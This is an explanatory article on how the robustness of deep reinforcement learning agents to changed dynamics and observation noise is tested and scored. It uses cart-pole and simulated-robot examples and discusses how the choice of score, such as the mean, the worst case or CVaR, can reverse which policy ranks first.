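# Measuring how robust deep reinforcement learning agents are to changed dynamics and noisy observations

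## Trained policies and the two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and tends to break things, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator and then use the finished network elsewhere, such as on a robot, in a power grid, or in a simulator with different settings. The new environment never matches the training simulator exactly. A motor may push less hard than the simulated one, or a sensor may read slightly high, and performance drops by an amount that nobody can determine by inspecting the network. Robustness researchers try to measure that drop before the network is deployed.

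### The cart and the pole

The standard small example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole up. The usual rules come from the *Cart Pole* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated tasks. The agent gets four readings: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and the pole's angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

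Formally this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (all possible combinations of the four numbers), a set of actions (the two pushes), a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything one needs to predict the next state, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The transition rule is what researchers mean by the dynamics. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

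$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor changes how bad a failure looks. With $\gamma = 1$, the return on the cart-pole is the number of steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500, so an agent that drops it after 100 steps scores a fifth of the maximum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 63 for the 100-step episode and 99 for a full one, so the same failure lowers the return by only about a third. Researchers often train on the discounted sum and report the undiscounted one.

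An agent usually receives an observation $o$ instead of the state itself. The observation depends on the state through a second rule, $p(o \mid s)$. If the observation does not determine which state the agent is in, the task is partially observable, and a good policy may need to remember earlier observations. The unperturbed cart-pole is fully observable because its four readings are the state.

Four training algorithms turn up again and again in robustness tests:

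- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the return that will follow each available action, and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly, in steps small enough that the new policy stays close to the old one.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy network together with networks that estimate returns, and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random.
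- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy network against two estimates of the return and uses the lower of the two.

DQN is the easiest to take apart. The quantity it estimates, written $Q^\star(s, a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It is an average over the states that may come next:

$$Q^\star(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a) + \gamma V^\star(s')\bigr],$$

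where $V^\star(s')$ is the value of the best action open to the agent in $s'$, that is, the largest $Q^\star$ there. The dynamics $P$ sit inside this equation. The numbers that a DQN learns are therefore right, at best, for the simulator in which it learned them. A faulty sensor does damage in another way: the agent looks up its estimates at the state the sensors report, and can read a perfectly accurate estimate in the wrong place. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, make this point: accurate values on clean states guarantee nothing about the action the agent picks on a nearby, altered input.

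Researchers often try two training methods to make agents more robust. Domain randomisation trains the agent on many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. For the cart-pole, *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varied the push force from 7 to 13, around its usual 10, and the pole length by a tenth either way. Adversarial training adds a second algorithm, the adversary, which applies disturbances to lower the agent's return while the agent learns to cope with them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early example, tested the resulting policies on simulated robots with altered mass and friction.

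### One step, five parts

"Robust" says little until one knows what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a tidy way to say it. They write down the joint probability of everything that happens in one step (state, observation, action, next state, reward) and split it into factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

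Each factor has its own mechanism behind it, and an experimenter can alter each one separately. On the cart-pole:

| Part | What it governs | A change one could make |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, $p(s_0)$ | Where an episode starts | Start with the pole leaning further |
| Observation, $p(o \mid s)$ | What the sensors report | Add an error to the angle reading |
| Executed action, $p(a \mid s, o)$ | How the policy runs as software | Round the network's outputs coarsely |
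| Next state, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | The physics | Lengthen the pole |
| Reward, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | The scoring | Pay less for each step |

The first factor counts as a separate part only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. If a longer pole sends the cart into states it never visited in training, those states are a consequence of the changed dynamics, not a second change.

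Model uncertainty means not knowing the transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ exactly, so the rule at test time may differ from the rule in training for some state and action that actually occur. Observation uncertainty means not knowing the observation rule $p(o \mid s)$ exactly, so it may likewise differ for some state that occurs. Experimenters can't apply uncertainty to a policy directly, so they choose specific altered rules, called perturbations, and run the policy under each. The perturbations that a test allows form its perturbation set.

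Model uncertainty first. According to the equations of motion in algorithmsbooks' *cart pole*, when the pole stands upright and still, a push of force $F$ gives it an angular acceleration of size

$$\frac{F / M}{\tfrac{\ell}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m}{M}\right)},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the pole, $m$ its mass, and $M$ the mass of cart and pole together. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) gives the usual values: a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 m, a push of 10 N. The acceleration comes to about 14.6 radians per second squared. Double the length of the pole, leave everything else alone, and it falls to 7.3. The state is the same and so is the push, but the pole responds half as fast, and a policy that learned on the short pole will misjudge every correction.

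Observation uncertainty affects the agent's readings but not the physics. In the tests by Venkatesh and colleagues, the agent sees a reading $\tilde{s}_t$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state $s_t$, while the cart still moves from $s_t$. They trained five DQN agents on the cart-pole from different random starting points, and all five scored a perfect 500 on clean readings. Random errors of up to 0.05 in each reading lowered the mean to 291. One agent still scored 500 and another 471, while the other three averaged about 161. An error of 0.05 is 2 per cent of the distance the cart may travel from the centre, but nearly a quarter of the angle the pole may lean.

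The two kinds of change can look different to the agent. *AdaRL* (2021) gave an agent camera images of the cart-pole, changing gravity and the mass of the cart in some tests and adding noise to the images in others. The noise is visible in a single image, but altered gravity leaves each image looking the same, so the agent could detect it only from the motion between images.

How a change is classified depends partly on what counts as the state. Wibowo and colleagues classify a new background colour as a change of initial state, because the scene itself differs from the moment of reset, but a moved camera as a change of observation. Someone who left the background out of the state would call both observation changes. Either choice seems harmless as long as an author states it.

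### Why motor noise is a change of dynamics

Noise can also distort an action after the policy chooses it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with both kinds of noise as $\tilde{s}_t = f_s(s_t; \sigma_s)$ followed by $\tilde{a}_t = f_a(\pi(\tilde{s}_t); \sigma_a)$. The sensor distorts the state, the policy acts on the distorted reading, and the motor distorts the action. The strengths of the sensor and motor distortions are set by $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$.

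It is tempting to file the second distortion under "action", and many benchmarks do. But suppose the policy picks push $a$ and the motor delivers push $\tilde{a}$ with probability $k(\tilde{a} \mid a)$. The next state then follows the rule

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}} k(\tilde{a} \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}).$$

This $P'$ is an ordinary transition rule that takes a state and the policy's action and returns probabilities for the next state. The policy is unchanged, but it now faces a Markov decision process with different dynamics. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which a random push replaces the agent's push on a simulated cart with probability $\rho$. Half of the random pushes match the agent's, so the cart receives the chosen push with probability $1 - \rho/2$. That is 85 per cent at $\rho = 0.3$ and 50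 per cent at $\rho = 1$, where the policy no longer has any influence on the cart.

The argument holds only if the noise is drawn independently at every step. If a motor sticks for several steps, the state must include the motor's condition for the formula to hold. In tasks that penalize the effort the motor delivers, the noise also changes the reward, though on the cart-pole the reward is 1 at every step regardless.

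Where motor noise belongs in the split also depends on what $a$ stands for, which Wibowo and colleagues do not define quite consistently. They introduce $a$ as the executed action, which would put motor noise under the third part of the split. But when they classify a published benchmark, they take $a$ to be the action before the noise and put the noise under dynamics. The second reading suits robustness tests better because these test the policy, and whatever happens after the policy's output belongs to its surroundings.

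A similar formula applies to sensor noise. If the policy has no memory and the noise is drawn independently at each step, the agent behaves exactly as if it followed another policy, $\pi'(a \mid s) = \sum_o p(o \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid o)$, in the original environment. Noisy observations therefore change the effective policy but not the environment, while changed dynamics do the reverse. The loss under noisy sensors comes entirely from poor choices of action. Under changed dynamics, the task may also have become harder or even impossible. For example, the 2025 cart-pole tests reduce the push force as far as zero, where no policy could balance the pole.

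### The mirrored camera

Watching what the agent sees can fail to reveal such changes, as an example from Wibowo and colleagues shows. An agent starts on either the left or the right, and a camera shows it which side it is on. Before the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.7 and the camera is accurate. Afterwards, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. In both cases, the camera shows the agent starting on the left with probability 0.7.

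| True side | Side the camera shows | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |

Two of the five parts have changed, the initial state and the observation, but the distribution of observations is the same because the camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases. The joint distribution of state and observation has changed completely, since no pair that occurred before occurs now.

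Suppose this agent's policy is to head right when it sees "left" and left when it sees "right", and it is rewarded for reaching the opposite side. It succeeded every time before the change and fails every time after it. A monitor that counted first observations would detect nothing unusual, because the change shows only once the agent moves and its image goes the wrong way. An experimenter who made the change knows what happened, but someone with only a deployed agent's log may not. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying which part changed from such data.

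### Robustness and its neighbours

The field has no agreed definition of robustness, as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found when it collected the existing ones. A workable definition is how well a trained policy keeps its performance under a stated set of perturbations, without further learning. Three other properties are similar enough to robustness that papers confuse them with it.

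Resilience is recovery after a disturbance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give separate formulas for robustness and resilience. They measure robustness as the expected return while a perturbation $u$ acts throughout the episode, averaged over the perturbation set. To measure resilience, they start the episode in the disturbed state that $u$ left behind and run it without further perturbation. On the cart-pole, a steady wind tests robustness, and knocking the pole to 8 degrees and then leaving it alone tests resilience. Li and colleagues describe some policies that recover well from bad starting states but fail under persistent noise, and others that withstand the noise but recover poorly, often because their training included few bad starting states.

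Other authors use "resilience" more loosely. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a trained agent on a simulated power grid and measured how long its reward fell and how long it then took to recover, about 190 and 110 steps in one stretch. But their attack continued during the recovery, so by the formulas of Li and colleagues this would partly measure robustness. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), on teams of robots, reserves "resilience" for systems that reorganise and adapt.

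Adaptation is further learning under the new conditions. If an agent goes on updating its network after the pole gets longer, it is adapting, and its later scores are weak evidence of how robust the original policy was. Memory blurs this distinction, because a network with memory can change its behaviour in response to recent experience while its weights stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues count that as adaptation too. For a test of robustness, it seems enough to report whether the policy has memory and whether the memory carries over between episodes.

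Generalisation is performance in new environments, which usually belong to a family, such as cart-poles that differ in gravity, masses, lengths and forces. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) calls these varying parameters the context. Robustness concerns departures from one nominal environment, the unperturbed one in which the policy was trained. The two overlap whenever the new environment is a perturbed version of the nominal one.

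### What a test is supposed to tell

In a typical experiment, *HypEMBER* (2026) trains its agents without noise, stops the training, and then raises the noise in the observations step by step while recording the return. In the 2025 cart-pole tests, a DQN agent trained at normal push strength had returns below about 260 when the push was 40 to 80 per cent weaker. Each score was an average over 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

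A robustness test result describes the agents tested, at the settings used. An engineer who wants to put such an agent on a real cart, with a worn motor and a slightly loose angle sensor, needs to know how it handles a combination that nobody tested. The experimenter chose which part of the step to alter, by how much, and how often to repeat the run, but conditions on the real cart may differ from those tested. The central question is what testing a fixed policy under chosen perturbations lets us conclude about those perturbations and about conditions outside the test.

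## How loss of performance is turned into a score

A robustness test produces a list of returns for each policy, one return per perturbation. To compare two policies, a researcher has to reduce each list to one or two numbers, and the method used often determines which policy looks more robust. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness.

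Take two policies for a walking robot, each tested at five levels of floor friction. Both trained at the middle level.

| Friction | Very low | Low | Nominal | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of policy A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Return of policy B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

A walks much better on ordinary floors and nearly fails on extreme ones. B is mediocre everywhere.

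### One table of returns, seven scores

Write $J(\pi, u)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $u$, with $u_0$ for no perturbation and $U$ for the perturbation set.

The degradation curve plots $J(\pi, u)$ against the size of $u$. A's curve drops from 100 to 80 one level away from nominal and to 20 two levels away, while B's goes from 60 to 55 to 50. The curve keeps nearly all the information, while every other score discards some. Its weakness is that different perturbations have no common unit of size for the horizontal axis. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy that works from camera images. The heaviest blur altered the images by only 13 per cent on their measure but cut performance to a third of nominal. A change of brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Their benchmark also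 sorts perturbations into four levels of severity, but the mildest level means gravity 10 per cent off for a hopping robot and motors at 40 per cent of normal strength for a reaching arm. Degradation curves can therefore be used to compare two policies under blur, but not to judge whether blur is worse than a change in gravity.

The share of nominal return retained is

$$\rho(\pi, u) = \frac{J(\pi, u)}{J(\pi, u_0)},$$

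which researchers often average over the set. A retains 60 per cent on average and B retains 90. A policy can do well on this score by being poor to begin with: a robot that stands still and earns 5 on every floor retains 100 per cent. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) shows how the score behaves on seven robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. The policy AVA-VLA succeeded in 95 per cent of unperturbed trials and CogACT in 94, but under perturbation CogACT led by 58 per cent to 50, so it retained more as well (62 per cent against 52). A third policy, UniVLA, fell from 79 per cent to about 40. It lost fewer percentage points than AVA-VLA (39 against 45) and still retained a smaller share, because it had less to lose. "How much did it lose?" has two answers here, and *LIBERO-MOR* recommends reading both together.

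The area under the curve adds up the whole degradation curve. For perturbation sizes $\delta_0 < \delta_1 < \dots < \delta_K$, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})\,\frac{J(\pi, \delta_{i-1}) + J(\pi, \delta_i)}{2}.$$

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, divides this area by the width of the range and a scaling constant. If the sizes are 0, 1 and 2 levels from nominal, dividing by the width gives 70 for A and 55 for B. Also dividing by each agent's nominal return gives 0.70 for A and 0.92 for B, which puts B ahead.

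The spacing of the perturbation sizes also affects the score. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing agents on altered observations, gives an example run with sizes 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. A plain mean would weight the four returns equally, but the area under the return curve gives 40 per cent of the weight to the return at 0.025 and 10 per cent to the unperturbed return.

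The mean over the perturbation set is

$$\bar{J}(\pi) = \sum_{u \in U} w(u)\, J(\pi, u),$$

where the weights $w(u)$ add up to 1 and are usually equal. A scores 60 and B scores 54. *UACER* (2025), for example, takes the average return over a sweep of masses and frictions as its measure of robustness.

The minimum over a grid is $\min_{u \in G} J(\pi, u)$, where $G$ is the finite list of perturbations the experimenter tried. By this measure B wins, 50 against 20. In theory, the worst-case return is the lowest expected return over the entire set $U$, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it this way for sets of transition rules. The worst friction level may fall between two grid points, so the grid minimum is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, even before any statistical error.

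Researchers who average over several training runs also have to decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose one run produces a policy that scores 0 on slippery floors and 100 on sticky ones, and another run produces a policy with the reverse scores. Each policy has a minimum of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. If the scores for each floor are averaged first, the minimum is 50, even though both policies score 0 on their worst floor.

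Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few per cent. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took it over from finance in the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes lies. The outcomes $X$ may be returns under different perturbations or returns from repeated episodes under one, and an author needs to say which. Over the five friction levels, the worst two average 20 for A and 50 for B. B still leads on the worst three (52 against 40) and just about on the worst four (52.5 against 50). A gets ahead only when all five count.

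The last score turns the question round and looks for the largest perturbation at which the policy still meets a required return $c$:

$$\delta^\star = \max\{\delta : J(\pi, u) \ge c \ \text{ for all } u \in U_\delta\},$$

where $U_\delta$ contains every perturbation of size up to $\delta$. With a required return of 70, A tolerates one level of friction change and B fails even on the nominal floor. With a required return of 50, B tolerates two levels and A still only one.

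Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, define such a score for faulty sensors. They let the probability of each observation drift by up to $\delta$ from its nominal value and find the largest $\delta$ at which the policy's value falls by no more than a chosen amount. This criterion limits the loss but doesn't require a minimum return, so with a limit of 20, B would pass at every friction level even though its return never reaches 70.

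Kraske and colleagues also prove that the worst-case return can only fall or stay level as $\delta$ grows, because a larger $U_\delta$ contains every smaller one. They can therefore find $\delta^\star$ by repeated halving, testing the middle of the range and moving up if the requirement holds there or down if it fails. Each test must use the worst case over all of $U_\delta$. A degradation curve can dip and recover, so checking only the return at size $\delta$ may miss a failure at a smaller size. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) computes a proven version of the score, a size of observation change within which the expected return is guaranteed to stay above a target.

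### The same reversal in a benchmark

Real policies also swap ranks, as A and B do. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built six simulated robot tasks and compared five training methods on five of them: a four-legged walker (Ant), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper (Hopper), a two-legged walker (Walker) and a humanoid that has to stand up (HumanoidStandup). They varied three parameters per task, such as floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass, over a uniform grid of all combinations. They trained each method ten times from different random starting points, for five million steps each time, and ran each resulting policy for five episodes in every environment on the grid.

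The baseline was plain TD3, trained only in the nominal environment. Domain randomisation drew its training parameters from the same set that the test grid covers. M2TD3, a version of TD3, trains against the parameters it estimates to be worst. In RARL, the method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, an adversary pushes the robot with external forces. In NR-MDP, an adversary mixes its own actions into the agent's.

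Zouitine and colleagues normalised each score $v$ as

$$\frac{v - v_{\mathrm{TD3}}}{|v_{\mathrm{M2TD3}} - v_{\mathrm{TD3}}|},$$

so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 by construction. Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

| Method | Worst case over the grid | Mean over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.0 ± 0.60 | 0.0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
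| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 scores best on the worst case and domain randomisation scores best on the mean, which is roughly what each method trains for. RARL beats plain TD3 on the worst case in all five tasks, but on the mean it does worse than TD3 in three of them and overall. Whether RARL looks like an improvement over TD3 therefore depends on which of the two scores is reported.

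The spreads are standard deviations over the ten training runs, averaged over the tasks, and on the worst case most of them are larger than the gaps between methods. Much of this spread comes from HumanoidStandup, where M2TD3 scored 1.0 ± 3.32 and domain randomisation 0.04 ± 4.1. Zouitine and colleagues say that such variation rules out statistical conclusions in many of the environments. The reversal is much clearer on Ant, which seems to repeat the pattern of policies A and B. M2TD3 had a raw worst-case return of 2,323 ± 649 there, against 20 ± 395 for domain randomisation, but domain randomisation had the higher mean return, at 7,501 ± 143 against 5,577 ± 317.

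The table's mean over the grid is taken mostly over robots very unlike the nominal one, because the grid is uniform in the parameters and the parameters range very widely. One of Ant's front legs has a nominal mass of 0.04, but the set runs from 0.01 to 3.0, and about 87 per cent of that range is more than ten times the nominal mass. Hopper's torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0 although its nominal value is 3.53, so the set doesn't contain the nominal environment.

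### What normalisation does to a comparison

Researchers normalise returns because reward scales differ between tasks. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) gives an extreme case from a set of humanoid tasks, where success means a return of 12,000 for reaching and 700 for walking. An average of raw returns over such tasks mostly reflects performance on the reaching task.

Rescaling can't change which of two policies is ahead on a single task, provided both go through the same formula, but it can change which is ahead on an average across tasks, because each task's scale acts as a weight. In the raw worst-case returns that Zouitine and colleagues publish, RARL averages 13,820 over the five tasks and domain randomisation averages 13,736. After normalising, domain randomisation leads by 0.52 to 0.33. The order reverses because HumanoidStandup supplies over 90 per cent of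 the raw total for both methods, and normalising reduces its weight.

The normalised average can give the same score to improvements of very different sizes. M2TD3 raised the worst-case return over plain TD3 by about 11 per cent on HumanoidStandup and by a factor of nineteen on Walker, from 114 to 2,214, but both improvements count as exactly 1.0.

Other authors choose other reference points. Chen and colleagues use

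$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean return over the test episodes and every method shares the same two reference returns. Scores may go below 0 or above 100. For Hopper, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. For a car-racing task 100 is the threshold at which people count the task as solved, and for a pushing task it is whatever a PPO agent managed without perturbation. An average over these tasks mixes three meanings of 100.

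The Hopper scale can also be used to check RRLS results. M2TD3's worst-case return on Hopper in RRLS was 274, which would be about 9 out of 100 on that scale, and plain TD3's would be about 3. M2TD3 therefore performs poorly in its worst Hopper environment, even though its normalised score is 1.0.

The same raw return can get different scores in different papers. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula with other reference returns. A return of 4,000 on the two-legged walker scores 87 on Chen and colleagues' scale and 101 on this one, so the same policy falls short of the reference in one paper and beats it in the other. (The two use slightly different versions of the simulated task.) *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) sets 1 at the return of a policy trained without any robustness method. *Beam Model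 Technical Report* (2026), whose developers kept replacing their upper reference with stronger models, states that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they share the same references. That rule seems right for robustness scores too.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that any single baseline, however carefully chosen, may favour one algorithm by accident, and so may the weights on the tasks. As a remedy, they try setting the weights on tasks and baselines by solving a two-player game, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weighting suits it. This gives less precise results than equal weighting. With 100 training runs per algorithm and task, far more than most published robustness tests use, the average width of the confidence intervals grew from about 0.150 under equal weights to 0.183.

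The share of performance a policy retains depends on which score counts as zero. In the reaching task of Chen and colleagues, the score is the negative of the distance to the goal, so 0 is perfect and a random policy gets −8.42. If a policy drops from −1 to −2 under perturbation, dividing the second score by the first gives 200 per cent retained, even though the policy got worse. Measured from the random policy's score instead, it drops from 7.42 to 6.42 and retains 87 per cent.

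### The spread of one policy's returns

All these scores are computed from $J(\pi, u)$, which is itself an average over episodes and so doesn't show how much the return varies between them. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) illustrate this in *Beyond Expected Return* with two policies for a robot that cooks breakfast. The first makes a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 per cent, while the second makes a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer the second policy.

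Flageat and colleagues call the spread of a policy's returns its reproducibility. They measure it by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns $R$ from their own median:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\bigl(|R - \mathrm{median}(R)|\bigr).$$

One proposal is to rank policies by a lower confidence bound, the mean return minus $\lambda$ times the spread of returns. The user chooses a larger $\lambda$ when inconsistent performance would do more harm. At $\lambda = 0$, the score is the mean return.

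They tested the idea on simulated robots, with the same noise in training and testing, ten training runs per method and 256 episodes per policy. One method was evolution strategies, which makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that raise the return. On Ant with random starting positions, SAC had a higher mean (7,269) than evolution strategies (5,306). With $\lambda = 2{,}000$, evolution strategies scored higher, at 4,627 against 3,646 for SAC.

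SAC's MAD was 1.7 and that of evolution strategies was 0.3, on returns in the thousands. Evolution strategies rank above SAC only if $\lambda$ is at least about 1,400, which means one point of spread counts as much as 1,400 points of return. It is hard to think of a user who would want that. The case for ranking evolution strategies first is stronger with noise on the actions, where SAC's MAD was about 119, compared with 0.9 for evolution strategies, and a $\lambda$ of about 20 is enough to reverse the order.

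A bigger problem is that the MAD can miss infrequent failures. If a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burnt one 0, the median is 100 and more than half of all mornings lie at distance 0 from it. The MAD is therefore 0, which would make the robot perfectly reproducible even though it burns breakfast every week. The other suggested measure, the interquartile range, is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is also 0, because failures on 15 per cent of mornings don't reach the 25th percentile. Both measures deliberately ignore outliers, which is sensible when outliers are flukes but not when they are the failures one is looking for. The standard deviation would be about 36. The CVaR of the worst 10 per cent of mornings would be 0 out of 100, which tells the owner that breakfast was burnt on all of them.

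For this reason, Chan and colleagues use separate measures, the interquartile range for the general width of the distribution and CVaR for its lower tail. They applied both to simulated robots and 60 Atari games, including to repeated runs of fixed policies. The algorithms with the best median return were not always the most reliable.

A perturbation can barely change an agent's mean return while making very low returns more common. For example, if extra friction makes a robot walk slightly faster but fall once in twenty episodes, a degradation curve based on mean return may look flat.

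### Worst case or average

One argument for worst-case scores is that an engineer usually deploys one machine on one floor. If that floor is very slippery, policy A returns 20, even though it returns 100 on ordinary floors. A mean lets good results in one place offset failures in another, which makes little sense when a failure breaks the machine. A minimum also requires the engineer to specify only which frictions are possible, not how common each one is.

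Training for the worst case can also help. *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs* (2024) used a toy problem with one safe state that gives a small reward and two states that give larger rewards but become risky under perturbation. In simulations, the policies became more cautious as the assumed perturbations grew, and they outperformed the nominally optimal policy when the environment changed in the relevant way.

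The objection to using the minimum is that it depends on a single point, usually at the edge of the set of conditions, and someone had to choose where that edge is. If the set includes a floor on which no robot can walk, or a cart-pole with a push force of zero, every policy gets the same score. Even with a less extreme set, a policy may give up a lot of ordinary performance for a small gain at the edge. RARL's results in RRLS appear to fit this pattern, and Zouitine and colleagues cite them as an example of how robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

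Optimising for robustness sometimes barely improves the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared a policy optimised for the nominal environment with two robust ones. One robust policy raised the worst case from 85.46 to 86.62, and the other was identical to the nominal policy.

One argument for averaging is that a mean uses every test result, so one unlucky grid point can't determine the score. The mean is also the right measure for someone who runs many robots on different floors and cares about their total output, provided each type of floor is as common in the test as in use.

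Weighting every point on a grid equally amounts to guessing that all the settings are equally likely, and for the RRLS grid, which includes very heavy legs, that guess is surely a poor one. In the friction example, suppose the two extreme levels together have probability $q$ and the other three share the rest equally. A then averages $20q + 86.7(1-q)$ and B averages $50q + 56.7(1-q)$, and the two are equal at $q = 0.5$. A wins on the uniform grid, where $q$ is 0.4. In a warehouse where the floor is wet or freshly rubberised more than half of the time, B would win on the mean as well.

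CVaR falls between the mean and the worst case, but it needs the same probabilities as the mean plus a choice of $\alpha$. *UACER* reports both an average over its sweep and the return under a new adversary trained against the frozen final policy. Publishing the return at every grid point gives readers more, since they can then select the frictions that occur on their own floors and weight them by probability.

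## Changed dynamics

To test how well a policy performs under different physics, experimenters freeze its weights and change the simulator. The simplest change is to a parameter, such as the mass of a robot's torso or the friction of the floor.

### Parameter sweeps

For a sweep, the experimenter picks a parameter and values above and below the nominal one. At each value, they run the frozen policy for multiple episodes and record the mean return, which gives a degradation curve. With two parameters, they test every combination and usually plot the results as a heat map.

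In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) ran an early test of how policies for the one-legged hopper cope with changes in torso mass. They trained three policies with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO), at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each over a range of masses. Each policy made the hopper fall over at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on. They trained a fourth policy with a method also called EPOpt, using masses drawn at random around 6. After a short initial phase, this policy learned only from the worst tenth of its episodes. It hopped well at every mass they tested.

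Each added parameter multiplies the number of environments in a sweep. Rajeswaran and colleagues later varied four parameters: torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint and joint inertia. Testing ten values of each would require 10,000 environments, and 200,000 episodes at 20 per environment. The sweeps in RRLS varied at most three parameters.

A sweep can also vary only the parameters the simulator has. If the simulated gears have no play, changing mass or friction will not show how well the policy performs with loose gears. The altered value also normally stays fixed for a whole episode, whereas a real floor can be dry in one place and wet in the next.

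### Outside forces and trained adversaries

Experimenters can also push the robot instead of changing its parameters. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* treats an error in the simulator's physics as an extra force. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

For a block on a frictionless track the idea is exact. A push $F$ gives a block of mass $m$ the acceleration $F/m$. If the real block has mass $m'$, the simulator still produces the right acceleration once one adds the force

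$$d = F\left(\frac{m}{m'} - 1\right).$$

For a block twice as heavy as the simulated one, $d = -F/2$, so the extra force must cancel half of every push, whichever way the push goes. A steady wind doesn't do that, because its force stays the same when the push changes. A policy that copes with constant wind therefore may not cope with a heavier robot, even though both tests change the dynamics. The force also has to act in the right place. RARL's adversary pushes the hopper only on its foot, which can't in general reproduce the effect of a heavier torso.

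An experimenter can train an adversary to choose the pushes instead of choosing them by hand. The experimenter freezes the agent's policy, decides which parts of the robot the adversary may push and how hard, and rewards the adversary with the negative of the agent's reward. After training the adversary with ordinary reinforcement learning, the experimenter records the policy's return against it.

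On a cart-pole task, the adversary in the 2017 tests learned to push a leaning pole further over. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to keep the pole from falling and could run off the end of the track, whereas it could have countered a push the other way by slowing down. A person listing test forces might well not think of pushing in the direction of travel.

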